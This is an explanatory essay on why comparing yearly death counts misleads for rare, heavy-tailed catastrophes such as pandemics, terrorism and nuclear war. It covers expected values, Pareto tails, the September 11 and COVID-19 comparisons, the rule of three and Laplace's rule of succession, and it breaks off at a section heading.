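# Why annual mortality comparisons mislead for rare and unprecedented catastrophes

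## What annual death comparisons are and what they assume

An annual mortality comparison is a claim about how serious a hazard is, based on comparing its deaths per year with those from familiar causes, usually car crashes, influenza, lightning or bathtub drownings. Journalists use such comparisons to calm or alarm readers, doctors to explain the risk of an operation, and officials to argue over where safety money should go. The method works well for hazards that kill a few people at a time every year, but badly for asteroid impacts, severe pandemics or nuclear war, where most of the deaths would come in very large events so rare that the record of recent years may contain none.

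In the United States of the early 1980s, motor vehicle accidents killed about 240 people per million each year and lightning killed 0.5, according to a table in *Appendix B Tables List* that draws on a 1982 book on risk analysis. Motor vehicle accidents were thus about 480 times as deadly. The table carries a warning about using its figures for risk comparisons, but this comparison of ordinary hazards is unlikely to mislead, because both rates come from counting deaths and would have been much the same the next year.

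A giant asteroid impact has never killed anyone in recorded history, but *The Danger from Asteroid Impact*, an explainer from the ATLAS telescope survey, which watches for incoming objects, estimates the average toll at about 1,000 deaths a year. Plane crashes kill about 100, yet ATLAS calls the comparison misleading. People die in plane crashes every year, whereas the asteroid figure averages perhaps a billion deaths, about once in a million years, over all the years without an impact. No actual year would resemble that average. The estimate can also change while actual deaths stay at zero. It fell to about 100 deaths a year because, by about 2010, astronomers had found some 85 percent of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre and established that none of those would hit the Earth in the next century.

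### Two meanings of "deaths per year"

The road figure is a recorded average and the asteroid figure is an expected value. Much of the confusion in this subject comes from treating them as the same. An invented example shows the difference.

A valley with 100,000 inhabitants lies below a dam. A small flood happens about once every ten years and drowns 10 people. The dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, and a failure would kill 20,000. Over the past fifty years, the valley has had five small floods, and the dam has not failed.

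| Term | Meaning | In the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded average | Deaths counted over a past period, divided by the number of years | 50 deaths in 50 years, or 1 a year |
| Expected annual deaths | The sum, over all possible events, of yearly probability times deaths | (0.1 × 10) + (0.001 × 20,000) = 21 a year |
| Individual risk | One person's chance of dying from the hazard in a year | 21 in 100,000, or 210 in a million, if everyone is equally exposed |
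| Exceedance probability | The chance that an event at least as deadly as a stated size begins in a given year | 0.001 for an event with 1,000 deaths or more |
| Return period | One divided by the yearly exceedance probability | 1,000 years for an event of that size |
| Base rate | The frequency of an event in a relevant class of past cases | 100 failures in 100,000 years of operation at similar dams, or 1 in 1,000 |
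| Heavy tail | The part of a distribution where a few extreme events account for most of the total | Dam failure supplies 20 of the 21 expected deaths |

The recorded average of 1 and the expected figure of 21 are both calculated correctly. At these odds, the valley had about a 95 percent chance of getting through fifty years without a dam failure, so the inhabitants should expect a quiet half-century whether the dam is this dangerous or perfectly sound. A return period of 1,000 years is an average interval, so it does not mean that the valley is safe for another 950. The dam could fail tomorrow, and the chance of at least one failure in a full thousand years is about 63 percent.

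The individual risk, 210 in a million, is close to the American road figure. Someone who knew only those two numbers would think the valley and the roads posed similar problems. The calculation included the danger from the dam only because other dams had failed before. For a hazard with no precedent, there may be no comparable past cases on which to base an estimate.

### From Starr to the micromort

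The practice of ranking technologies by their death records owes a good deal to *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, a 1969 paper by the engineer Chauncey Starr. Starr set out to measure how much accidental death the public would accept in return for a technology's benefits. He reasoned that society had already found acceptable balances by trial, error and correction, so accident statistics would reveal them. His best-known result was that people accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.

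Starr stated two assumptions behind his method, which Otway and Cohen (1975) quote in *Revealed Preferences*. He assumed that national accident records are adequate to reveal consistent patterns of death, and that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to support predictions. Otway and Cohen then refitted his data. Starr had suggested that acceptable risk rises with about the third power of benefit, but they got a power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and about six for involuntary ones, the latter from just three data points. Their two fitted lines crossed, so the ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk was not fixed at 1,000 or any other value. They concluded that the results depended too heavily on how the data were handled. The formulas have not held up, but people still judge new technologies against past deaths, which requires both of Starr's assumptions.

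Ten years later, Wilson (1979), in *Analyzing the daily risks of life*, put the approach in a form a newspaper could print, a list of activities that each raise the chance of death by one in a million. A University of Delaware lecture slide, *Risks That Increase Probability of Death by One in a Million*, reproduces the list. Its entries include smoking 1.4 cigarettes, cycling 10 miles, driving 300 miles, flying 1,000 miles by jet, and living within five miles of a nuclear reactor for 50 years (the risk being an accident). The driving entry could come from a count of crashes, but the reactor entry had to come from a calculation about accidents that had not happened. The list gives both in the same unit, so a reader cannot tell which risks were counted and which were calculated.

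The decision analyst Ronald Howard coined the word "micromort" for a one-in-a-million chance of death. Scientific American's *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk* dates the term to 1980, though Spiegelhalter and Pearson (2010), in *Understanding uncertainty*, trace the suggestion to the 1970s. Running a marathon carries a risk of about seven micromorts. Howard (1989), in *Microrisks for Medical Decision Analysis*, recommended the unit to doctors and patients, and noted for reference that Americans then faced about 270 micromorts a year from motor vehicles.

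A micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, is about the right unit for a patient deciding whether to have a risky scan, because the risk falls on one person and the hospital can look up how earlier patients fared. But it measures only one person's chance of dying, not whether people would die separately or together. Suppose each of the world's eight billion people faces one micromort a year from some hazard. That could mean 8,000 scattered deaths every year, or a one-in-a-million chance each year that everybody dies at once.

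### Where the comparison works

Road deaths are the model case because they are so regular. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2006) examined fatal crashes in the United States from 1996 to 2000. The monthly total ranged from about 2,500 in February to about 3,500 in August, but a month's largest departure from its five-year average was typically around 115 crashes, or 3 to 4 percent. An analyst can detect quite small changes against a baseline that steady.

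Gigerenzer used it to look for indirect deaths from the attacks of September 11, 2001. He suspected that many Americans had avoided flying afterwards, driven instead, and died on the road. Air travel was 20 percent lower in October 2001 than a year before. Driving on rural interstate highways, which had been growing by about 1 percent a year, rose by 5.2 percent in the last three months of 2001. Fatal crashes exceeded the baseline for twelve months in a row, by a total of 1,505. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that makes 1,595 deaths, about six times the 256 people who died aboard the four hijacked planes.

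Gigerenzer called the number an estimate, and it has drawn objections. His first version of the study, which covered only three months, prompted a reply under the same title, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, with a subtitle about whether the study is an example of the ecological fallacy, the error of inferring individual behaviour from group totals. National figures can show fewer flights, more driving and more deaths without showing that the people who died had given up flying. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan's findings, reported in the University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004), are harder to reconcile with his estimate. They found 1,018 extra deaths in the last three months of 2001, but the largest increase was on local roads, where driving does not replace flying. On rural interstates, traffic grew by 4 percent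 more than expected and deaths by only 1 percent.

The surplus looks real. The excess in an average month was barely larger than the usual extreme, but twelve such months in a row are hard to attribute to chance. Deaths also rose more in the states where driving rose more. The cause is less certain, because flying had become less convenient, with new airport security, as well as more frightening. The size is also uncertain, even though death statistics are rarely better than these. For October to December 2001, Gigerenzer's method gives about 340 extra deaths, a third of the Michigan figure, because the two teams projected the normal level of deaths differently.

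This reasoning works without official statistics, as long as the events are frequent. In *Jared Diamond on Common Risks*, Schneier retells a story from the geographer Jared Diamond, whose companions in New Guinea refused to camp under a dead tree. Diamond thought this bordered on paranoia until he noticed that he heard a tree fall every night he spent in the forest. His companions had seen enough trees fall to know that a small nightly risk adds up. If the chance of a tree landing on the sleeper is 1 in 1,000 a night, a person who sleeps under dead trees every night has about a 31 percent chance of dying within a year and about a two-thirds chance within three years.

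### What has to be true

Comparing hazards by yearly deaths works only if there are many separate events, the record is long enough to include the large ones, the rate is stable, and deaths per year is the right measure for the question. Road deaths come close to meeting all four conditions, but a hazard without precedent may meet none of them.

Separate events matter because chance variation among them averages out. In 2017 the Royal Statistical Society chose 69 as its International Statistic of the Year. This is the average number of Americans killed each year in lawnmower accidents, compared with two killed by immigrant jihadist terrorists. Fenton and Neil (2018), in *Are lawnmowers a greater risk than terrorists?*, objected that the two tolls vary in very different ways. Lawnmower deaths are largely independent of one another. If 69 is the true average, chance alone will typically move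 the yearly total by about eight (the square root of 69), and a doubling is next to impossible. But one terrorist cell can kill thousands in a morning, and the average of two left out September 11. An unprecedented catastrophe is the extreme case, because a single event with a single cause would account for all the deaths.

The start date often determines whether a record includes the large event, as with counts of terrorism deaths that omit September 11. In Good Authority's *You're more likely to be fatally crushed by furniture* (2015), Andrew Shaver wrote that since the attacks Americans had been no more likely to die by terrorism than under falling televisions and furniture. Scott Alexander answered on his blog, Slate Star Codex, that this count began the day after the worst attack. He got 5 to 10 deaths a year starting from September 12, 2001, and about 200 starting two days earlier.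 His starker example was Haiti, where earthquakes had killed nobody if the count began on January 13, 2010, but about 20,000 people a year if it began on January 11. He conceded that neither window is the correct one. For an unprecedented hazard, every possible window gives zero deaths, so changing the start date makes no difference.

Annual comparisons also assume that death rates are stable. For heart disease, cancer or road accidents, one year's death rate is a good guide to the next. *Is it fair to compare terrorism and disaster with other causes*, from Our World in Data, centres on the contrast between such causes and terrorism and natural disasters. Even the familiar rates change over decades. On Wilson's list, a flight from Boston to Los Angeles, about 2,600 miles, carries the same risk as driving some 780 miles. Gigerenzer, writing 27 years later, cites an estimate of 12 miles of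 driving. Flying had become far safer in between, and the later estimate counts risk per flight instead of per mile.

Human adversaries make the problem worse. John Mueller and Mark Stewart compare the roughly six Americans a year killed by Islamist extremists since 2001 with the far larger number who drown in bathtubs. In their abstract, reprinted in *John Mueller and Mark Stewart on the Risks of Terrorism* (Schneier, 2018), they address two obvious replies that don't apply to bathtubs: the toll may be low because counterterrorism works, and terrorists may learn from experience. When a hazard arises from a new weapon or technology, most of the years in the record come from before it was possible.

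Finally, even if we knew the expected annual deaths from such a hazard exactly, deaths per year might still be the wrong thing to compare. A post at Lawfare, a national security site, discusses a columnist's remark that bathroom deaths could increase fiftyfold without threatening civil order, but terrorist attacks could not. A death count leaves out what happens to the survivors. Hospitals, governments and nearly eight billion people remain after 8,000 scattered deaths, but nobody remains if everyone dies at once. An annual average cannot reflect that difference, whatever weight one thinks it deserves.

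## Checking whether a past average predicts future deaths

The quickest check on a recorded average is to ask whether one event could kill more people than have died in the whole record. A dam failure could do so in the valley below the dam, so the recorded average there is a poor guide to future deaths. It is hard to imagine one lawnmower accident killing more people than thirty years of them, so the lawnmower average easily passes the check.

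Future events can be worse than the worst one on record. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Nassim Taleb (2020) gives the example of levees designed to hold back the worst flood on record. That flood exceeded the previous record, so levees designed by the same method before it came would have failed.

Statisticians call a hazard thin-tailed if no single event can contribute much to the total. Heart attacks are an example, since no single day will ever account for 99 percent of a year's cases. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) attributes harm in thin-tailed cases to the combined effect of many events, and harm in heavy-tailed cases to the largest one. Taleb's test is to imagine reading that two billion people have suddenly died. Ebola would be a far more likely cause than diabetes or tangled bedsheets, even though diabetes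 kills many more Americans in an ordinary year.

### Deaths that come one at a time

Suppose household accidents kill 400 people a year on average, each independently of the others. The yearly total then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, and typically strays from 400 by about 20. A formula called the Chernoff bound, which *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) states and proves, puts a ceiling on the chance of a much worse year. For an average of λ deaths and a higher total m:

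P(total ≥ m) ≤ exp(−λ × [(m/λ) ln(m/λ) − m/λ + 1])

For a year with 800 deaths, the bracket equals 2 ln 2 − 1, or about 0.386. Multiplying by 400 gives about 154.5, so the probability is at most e^−154.5, or about 10⁻⁶⁷. Even a year with 500 deaths has a probability below 1 in 100,000.

The 10⁻⁶⁷ figure can be proved by giving each year a score that starts at 1 and doubles with every death. For a Poisson count that averages 400, the average score is e⁴⁰⁰. A year with 800 or more deaths scores at least 2⁸⁰⁰. If such years made up more than e⁴⁰⁰/2⁸⁰⁰ of all years, or about 10⁻⁶⁷, they alone would push the average score above e⁴⁰⁰, which is impossible.

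The 10⁻⁶⁷ bound on the chance that household deaths will double holds only while deaths stay independent and the average stays the same. It should not be taken as the real chance, because a dangerous new product or a change in how coroners classify deaths could double the count. If 800 deaths did occur, the sensible conclusion would be that one of the two assumptions had failed. Taleb similarly argues that anyone who reports a "ten-sigma" event, one that lies ten standard deviations from the average, has probably chosen the wrong distribution.

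Although one enormous event can rule out thin tails, a record without one can't establish them, because heavy-tailed hazards also produce no extreme events most of the time. For example, the risk of an extreme loss in Argentina's stock market looked much lower before the crash of 12 August 2019 than it did a day later.

The record alone cannot show that a hazard is thin-tailed, so the analyst also has to look at how it kills. A drowning in a swimming pool does not make the neighbours more likely to drown, as Taleb points out, whereas an infectious disease can spread to them. Some models nevertheless treat contagion as thin-tailed. *Why are public health authorities not concerned about Ebola in the US?* (2014) notes that a standard model uses a Poisson distribution for the number of people each patient infects, and contrasts this with a power law, which is heavy-tailed and makes large values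 much more probable. If patients infect two others on average, the Poisson model puts the chance that a patient infects 82 below 10⁻⁹⁷, yet in 2015 one emergency-room patient in Seoul infected 82 people with the coronavirus MERS.

### When one event supplies most of the deaths

Suppose a catastrophe would kill 80 million people and has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. Its expected annual deaths are 800,000, or 2,000 times the figure for household accidents. But about 74 percent of 30-year records (0.99³⁰) would show no deaths from it, and anyone who relied on them would rank it below household accidents. Every other record would overstate the risk, because even one event in thirty years gives an average of 2.7 million deaths a year, more than three times the expected figure.

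Most real hazards come in many sizes, and the simplest heavy-tailed model for them is the Pareto distribution. If L is the smallest event that counts and α (the tail exponent) describes how quickly larger events become rarer, the chance that an event exceeds size x is:

P(X > x) = (L/x)^α, for x of at least L

A smaller α means a heavier tail. When α is greater than 1, the average size of an event is αL/(α − 1). When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite. Sorting the events into bands, from L to 2L, from 2L to 4L, and so on, shows why. At α = 1, each band contains half as many events as the band below it, but they are twice as deadly, so every band adds the same amount to the average. There are infinitely many bands, so the sum is infinite. It is also infinite when α is below 1, because each band adds more than the one before. When α is above 1, each band adds less than the one before,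 and the sum is finite.

No event can kill more people than are alive, so the true average is always finite. But with an exponent of 1 or less, that average depends heavily on the maximum death toll the analyst assumes, and the record contains no events near that size to guide the choice.

A record of past events can badly mislead even when the true average is finite. If deaths per event follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1.1, and the smallest event kills 1,000 people, the average is 11,000 deaths per event. But about 93 percent of events kill fewer than that, and half kill fewer than 1,900. Half of all expected deaths come from events that kill more than about a million people, and only 1 event in 2,048 is that large. A record of 100 events has a 95 percent chance of containing none of them.

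Most records from a heavy-tailed distribution contain no giant event, so their averages are too low. A few do contain one and have averages far too high, which cancels out the error across all possible records. Collecting more data improves the average very slowly. For a Pareto distribution with an exponent of about 1.13, *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) estimates that it would take 10¹⁴ events to make the average as reliable as that of 30 observations from a bell curve.

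Taleb proposes estimating the exponent from recorded events, then calculating the average from the formula instead of from the death counts. For wars that killed at least 10,000 people, with tolls rescaled, this method gives a mean of about 31 million deaths per war, compared with a recorded mean of 9 million. This is probably an improvement, but when the exponent is close to 1, a small error in it can double the estimated deaths. An exponent of 1.2 gives an average of 6 times the minimum death toll, 1.1 gives 11 times, and 1.05 gives 21 times.

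### An attack the size of September 11

The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly six times as many people as the next deadliest terrorist attack on record. In *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) tested whether they were a fluke by estimating how likely an attack that large was, given the sizes of all the others.

In "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events", Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They counted an attack as catastrophic if it killed at least 2,749 people, the reported toll of the September 11 attack in New York. They first removed that attack from the data so that it could not influence the estimate. Then they drew a new set at random from the remaining attacks, allowing repeats, and fitted a curve to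 the deadliest of these, in most versions those with ten or more deaths. From that curve they calculated the chance that at least one attack would kill 2,749 or more people. They repeated the procedure 10,000 times and averaged the results. This technique, called a bootstrap, shows how much the estimate depends on which attacks happened to be in the record.

They also tried several curves, because nobody knows the true shape of the tail.

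| Curve fitted to the tail | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, for attacks with 10 or more deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, with the start of the tail estimated afresh each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

Under the first power law, any one deadly attack has about a 1 in 37,000 chance of being at least as large as September 11. Over more than 13,000 attacks, the chance of at least one that large is 30 percent. Clauset and Woodard concluded that September 11 was neither an outlier nor statistically unlikely.

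The data could not show which curve was right, because all of them fitted the recorded attacks acceptably, but the key estimate differed by a factor of three between curves. Even that range is too narrow, because Clauset and Woodard's estimate rose to 56 percent when they separated the attacks by type of weapon.

A curve can appear to fit the data and still be wrong about the largest events. In *The Long Tail of Disaster*, Downey fitted a log-normal model to the energy of about 800,000 earthquakes in Southern California. The fit looked good on an ordinary graph, but the model predicted that fewer than one in a million earthquakes would exceed magnitude 5, when about 170 in a million did. A heavier-tailed curve fitted much better. It implied an earthquake above magnitude 8 about every 43 years, while the US Geological Survey forecast one every 522 years. Downey's margin of error included both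 figures.

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack on this scale between 2012 and 2021. If deadly attacks continued at about 2,000 a year, the three curves put the chance at 19 to 46 percent. The range was 4 to 12 percent at 400 attacks a year and 64 to 94 percent at 10,000, so the forecast depended at least as much on the number of attacks as on the shape of the tail. It also assumed that future attacks would follow the same distribution as past ones. Clauset and Woodard thought this assumption was reasonable worldwide over a few decades but unlikely to hold for much longer.

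### Bathtubs and terrorists

The political scientist John Mueller gave the popular version of the bathtub comparison in Reason's *Why We Should Fear Bathtubs More Than Terrorists*, putting a person's chance of dying in a bathtub at about one in a million and of dying from terrorism at about one in 3.5 million. Mueller and Stewart report in *Terrorism and Bathtubs* that 431 Americans drowned in bathtubs in 2011. Terrorists killed 3,463 people in the United States from 1970 to 2016, or 74 a year, and 86 percent of those deaths came in 2001. Starting the count in 2002 lowers an American's yearly risk of dying from terrorism from 1 in 4 million to 1 in 39 million. Bathtubs killed more people a year on either count, so the starting date does not change which risk is larger in this comparison.

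The columnist Justin Fox, writing for Bloomberg View, called comparing terrorism deaths with deaths from bathtubs and ladders a mistake for three reasons. Terrorists set out to spread fear, so an attack does damage beyond its deaths. Bathtubs and ladders are useful, and people tolerate risks that bring them benefits. His third reason was statistical, the same objection Fenton and Neil later raised about lawnmowers. Baruch Fischhoff, a past president of the Society for Risk Analysis, told him, "People who just look at the average are doing the analysis wrong." Fox added that terrorism deaths have such a heavy tail that even 50 years of data may not be enough to predict the next year's deaths. He noted that American house prices had not fallen nationally for more than 50 years before 2006, and that the belief that they wouldn't fall made the collapse both more likely and more costly.

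The law professor Kenneth Anderson (2017) agreed with Fox in *The Bathtub Fallacy and Risks of Terrorism*. He added that if the policy debate starts from a 1 in 4 million chance of death, hardly any security measure can look worthwhile, and nobody will bother to work out its costs and benefits.

Mueller and Stewart call the bathtub comparison only a first cut, and they also count property damage, lost business and fear. The United States was spending about $115 billion a year on domestic counterterrorism. They estimate that this money would be well spent only if it prevented 23 attacks a year like the London bombings of 2005, which killed 52 people and cost about $5 billion in all. They also doubt that security measures explain the low death toll. The authorities foiled 97 of the 124 Islamist plots against the United States between September 11 and the end of 2017, but most of the plotters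 were inept. Mueller and Stewart think that the plotters, if left alone, might have raised the average from 6 deaths a year to 12 or 18.

Their answer on heavy tails is less convincing. They point out that tornado deaths vary up to twentyfold from year to year and can still be analyzed sensibly. But that variation does little harm if the record is long enough to include tornadoes close to the worst possible. With terrorism, people fear an attack much worse than any so far. They also describe September 11 as an aberration because almost no other attack has done a tenth as much damage. Clauset and Woodard's results weaken that argument, since a large gap between the worst event and the next worst is not unusual in heavy-tailed data.

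On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander mentions a friend who worries less about suicide bombers than about a group that steals a nuclear weapon and kills three million people. If such an attack had a yearly chance of about 1 in 8,400, expected deaths from terrorism would rise from 74 a year to 431, the same as for bathtubs. We cannot tell from a 47-year record whether the real chance is higher or lower than that.

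Mueller and Stewart do have evidence about nuclear terrorism. In 2004 the Harvard scholar Graham Allison judged a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade more likely than not. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city, by terrorism or other means, at 20 percent a year. Neither happened. Eleven years without such an explosion are strong evidence against Garwin's figure, which gave that outcome only a 9 percent chance, but almost no evidence against a figure of 1 in 8,400 a year, which makes it 99.9 percent likely.

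Someone could take heavy tails seriously and reject the bathtub comparison, yet still agree with Mueller and Stewart that the security budget is too large. They cite a value of $7.5 million per life, which makes three million deaths a loss of $22.5 trillion. To pay for itself by preventing nuclear terrorism, spending of $115 billion a year would have to lower the yearly chance by about half a percentage point, far more than 1 in 8,400, which is about a hundredth of a percentage point. Counting the destruction of a city as well as the deaths would make the spending easier to justify.

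### Influenza and the new coronavirus

In late January 2020, KFF Health News' *Something Far Deadlier Than The Wuhan Virus Lurks Near You* compared the new coronavirus with influenza. The coronavirus had killed 26 people, while influenza had killed 6,600 Americans that winter and its season had not yet peaked. William Schaffner, a professor of preventive medicine at Vanderbilt University, said the coronavirus would be "a blip on the horizon in comparison" and called the risk trivial. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) carried the same article on 29 January.

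Others made the same comparison as the count rose. Mother Jones (2020), following guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, did so at the end of January, when the virus had killed just over 100 people in China. An editorial in TribLive, a Pennsylvania news outlet, compared about 170 deaths in China with the 337,000 Americans who had died of influenza from 2010 to 2019. By 13 February the coronavirus had killed more than 1,300 people. *Flu kills 12,000 in 4 months. Is coronavirus panic overblown?* (Johnson, 2020) compared that toll with at least 12,000 influenza deaths in the United States.

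The coronavirus had killed about 640,000 people by 25 July, according to Taleb and colleagues. In about seven months, it had nearly matched the World Health Organization's upper estimate of 650,000 influenza deaths worldwide in a full year, even though governments almost everywhere had acted to slow its spread. Mother Jones had already changed its headline in March and added a note saying that the world's understanding of the two diseases had changed considerably.

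The January figures were accurate as reported, but it was a mistake to treat a running total as an annual rate. Deaths rose fiftyfold, from 26 to 1,300, in about three weeks, and a total growing that fast cannot be meaningfully compared with a seasonal average. The KFF Health News article included the crucial fact that each patient appeared to be infecting about two others. It also quoted the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, who warned that coronaviruses can be unpredictable.

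In fairness to Schaffner, many feared outbreaks do fade. SARS reached 26 countries in 2002 and 2003 and caused a global panic, but killed 774 people, none of them American. MERS infected only two people in the United States, and both survived. Someone who called both outbreaks a blip for Americans would have been right, and would have avoided closed hotels and cancelled flights. The articles also gave sound advice to get vaccinated against influenza. The TribLive editorial said outright that it was not urging people to care less about the coronavirus.

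The earlier outbreaks supported the claim that the new virus would probably fade, but not Schaffner's claim that the risk was trivial. Suppose that nine outbreaks in ten kill 800 people each and the tenth kills a million. A forecaster who always predicts a small outbreak will be right 90 percent of the time, but the average outbreak kills about 100,000 people.

### Forecasts that give a single number

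The gap between the most likely outcome and the average also undermines more technical forecasts. When the pandemic began, many research groups published a single predicted death toll, and critics later attacked them for getting it wrong. Taleb and colleagues argue that both sides misunderstood the problem, because no single number can describe the possible tolls when the distribution has a heavy tail. In one of their examples, a log-normal distribution with high variance, 85 percent of outcomes fall below the mean and half fall below 13 percent of it. A forecaster who gives the mean will therefore usually predict too many deaths and look alarmist, while one who gives the median will usually be closer to the outcome but will badly understate the expected deaths.

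Epidemics are especially prone to this because they grow exponentially. An outbreak that doubles every four days grows about 33,000-fold in sixty days. If it doubles every three days, it grows about a million-fold. A one-day error in the doubling time therefore changes the forecast by a factor of 32.

Taleb and colleagues show how such errors can produce a heavy tail from a thin one. Suppose the total growth r over some period is uncertain and follows an exponential distribution, a thin-tailed curve on which the chance that r exceeds any value v is e^(−λv). The death toll is proportional to e^r. The chance that e^r exceeds x equals the chance that r exceeds ln x. This chance is x^(−λ), so e^r follows a Pareto distribution with exponent λ. Taleb and colleagues drew a million values of r with λ = ½. The growth figures looked unremarkable, but a single draw dominated the corresponding tolls,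 whose theoretical mean was infinite. Real epidemics run out of people to infect, so the formula cannot hold for arbitrarily large tolls, but Cirillo and Taleb's study of historical epidemics also found an exponent below 1.

A small risk to each person can hide the risk of many people dying at once. John Ioannidis and two co-authors calculated that in 17 of 24 places hit hard by the coronavirus, a person under 65 faced a daily risk of death equal to that of driving between 13 and 101 miles. Taleb and colleagues dispute the figure and add that it would not help even if it were correct. If a thousand more people than usual die, the cause is almost certainly the virus rather than car crashes, because crashes are not contagious. The driving comparison might still help a 40-year-old judge how much danger they had been in during that season, but a government could not use it to predict how many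 people would die if it did nothing.

Instead of a single number, forecasters can give an exceedance probability, such as the chance that more than 100,000 people will die. Taleb and colleagues accept that forecasters can sometimes estimate these probabilities well even when they can't estimate the mean, but call them essentially useless for managing risk because they leave out how far beyond 100,000 the toll might go. That seems too strong, since a hospital with 500 beds has good reason to want to know the chance that it will need more than 500. But an insurer who must pay for every death also needs to know the size of the excess, which requires modelling the tail beyond the worst case on record, as Dutch engineers do when they decide how high to build the country's dykes.

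## Estimating the rate of an event that has never happened

Dutch engineers can estimate the chance of a flood worse than any on record by extending a curve fitted to past floods. Nobody can do the same for a war in which states use nuclear weapons on each other, because none has happened in the 81 years since 1945. The recorded average for such wars is zero deaths a year. A yearly chance of zero fits that record best, but a chance of 1 in 200 a year would still have produced 81 years without such a war two times out of three.

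A period of observation in which the event never occurred is good evidence against a high rate, but it does little to show which low rate is right. Analysts can use it to set an upper bound, the highest rate that remains reasonably plausible. Calculating expected annual deaths, however, requires a best estimate of the rate, which may be many times lower than that bound.

### The rule of three

Doctors face this problem whenever a new treatment has not yet harmed anyone. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder for surgeons, warns against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong. It recommends a rule that the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If none of n patients had the bad outcome, we can be 95 percent confident that its chance is at most 3/n.

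The rule takes two lines to derive. If each trial independently carries a chance p of the event, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which a record that clean would have had only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. With n = 81, this approximation gives 3.7 percent a year and the exact equation gives 3.6 percent. Both calculations assume that someone would have survived to keep the record, however bad the war.

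The 3.6 percent bound depends on the confidence level, which is chosen by convention. The same 81 years give a bound of 5.5 percent at 99 percent confidence and 0.9 percent at 50 percent confidence. The bound therefore does not show that the annual chance of war is 3.6 percent, or even that it is probably close to that.

Short records give very weak bounds. After four event-free years, the 95 percent upper bound on the annual probability is about 53 percent. The shortcut gives 75 percent because it is inaccurate for so few trials. A technology with a 53 percent chance of causing a disaster each year would still get through its first four years about one time in twenty. Lowering the bound to 1 percent would take about 300 event-free years, and lowering it to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000. No new technology can have a record that long, so its record so far cannot show that its yearly risk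 is small.

### Laplace and Jeffreys

A best estimate requires a prior, which is a set of weights the analyst assigns to the possible rates before looking at the record. Bayes's rule multiplies each weight by how likely the record would be if that rate were the true one. The average of the rates, using these updated weights, is the chance of the event in the next trial.

Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902), supposed that an unknown probability might have any value from zero to one, and gave every value equal weight. After n clean trials, the weight on each value p is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average is:

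∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of an event in the next trial as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of events in n past trials. This is the observed frequency after adding one imaginary trial with the event and one without. If the event has never happened, the estimate is 1/(n + 2). Applying the rule to the sunrise, Laplace counted 1,826,213 days in 5,000 years of history and calculated odds of 1,826,214 to one in favor of the sun rising again the next day.

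A different prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, weights each value of p in proportion to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which favours values near zero and one over those in the middle. It puts about 6 percent of its weight on yearly rates below 1 percent, compared with 1 percent for Laplace's prior. Both belong to the beta family, whose weights are proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ and whose average is a/(a + b). Each trial without the event adds 1 to b. After n such trials, the average is Laplace's 1/(n + 2) if a and b both start at 1, and the Jeffreys estimate of 0.5/(n + 1) if both start at ½.

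| Method | Belief before the record begins | Yearly chance after 81 clean years | Deaths a year if a war kills 100 million | Yearly chance after 4 clean years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent upper bound | None | At most 3.6% | At most 3.6 million | At most 53% |
| Laplace | All rates equally likely | 1.2% | 1.2 million | 17% |
| Jeffreys | Rates near 0 and 100% more likely than middling ones | 0.6% | 0.6 million | 10% |

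Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to the World Health Organization's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026). The estimated annual toll of nuclear war is about the same under Laplace's rule and about half that under Jeffreys's, while the bound allows for three times as many deaths. These figures also assume that a nuclear war would kill 100 million people, and halving that number would halve every figure in that column. WHO's fact sheet *Road traffic injuries* (2026), published two months earlier, gives 1.19 million road deaths a year, less than 3 percent more. The Laplace and Jeffreys figures differ by a factor of two, though they come from the same record.

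Using an upper bound instead of an estimate, even out of caution, can understate a danger as well as exaggerate it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives an example from Smith's own family. His newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affected 1 baby in 250,000, so the chance that she had it depended heavily on how often the test gave false positives, and it had never given one. The rule of three puts that rate at 3 in 13,000 at most, which would make her chance of having the disorder just under 2 percent. The best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, would make it 5.3 percent, about three times as high. In a comparison of yearly deaths, however, using a bound for one hazard and an estimate for the other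 exaggerates the first.

### What counts as a trial

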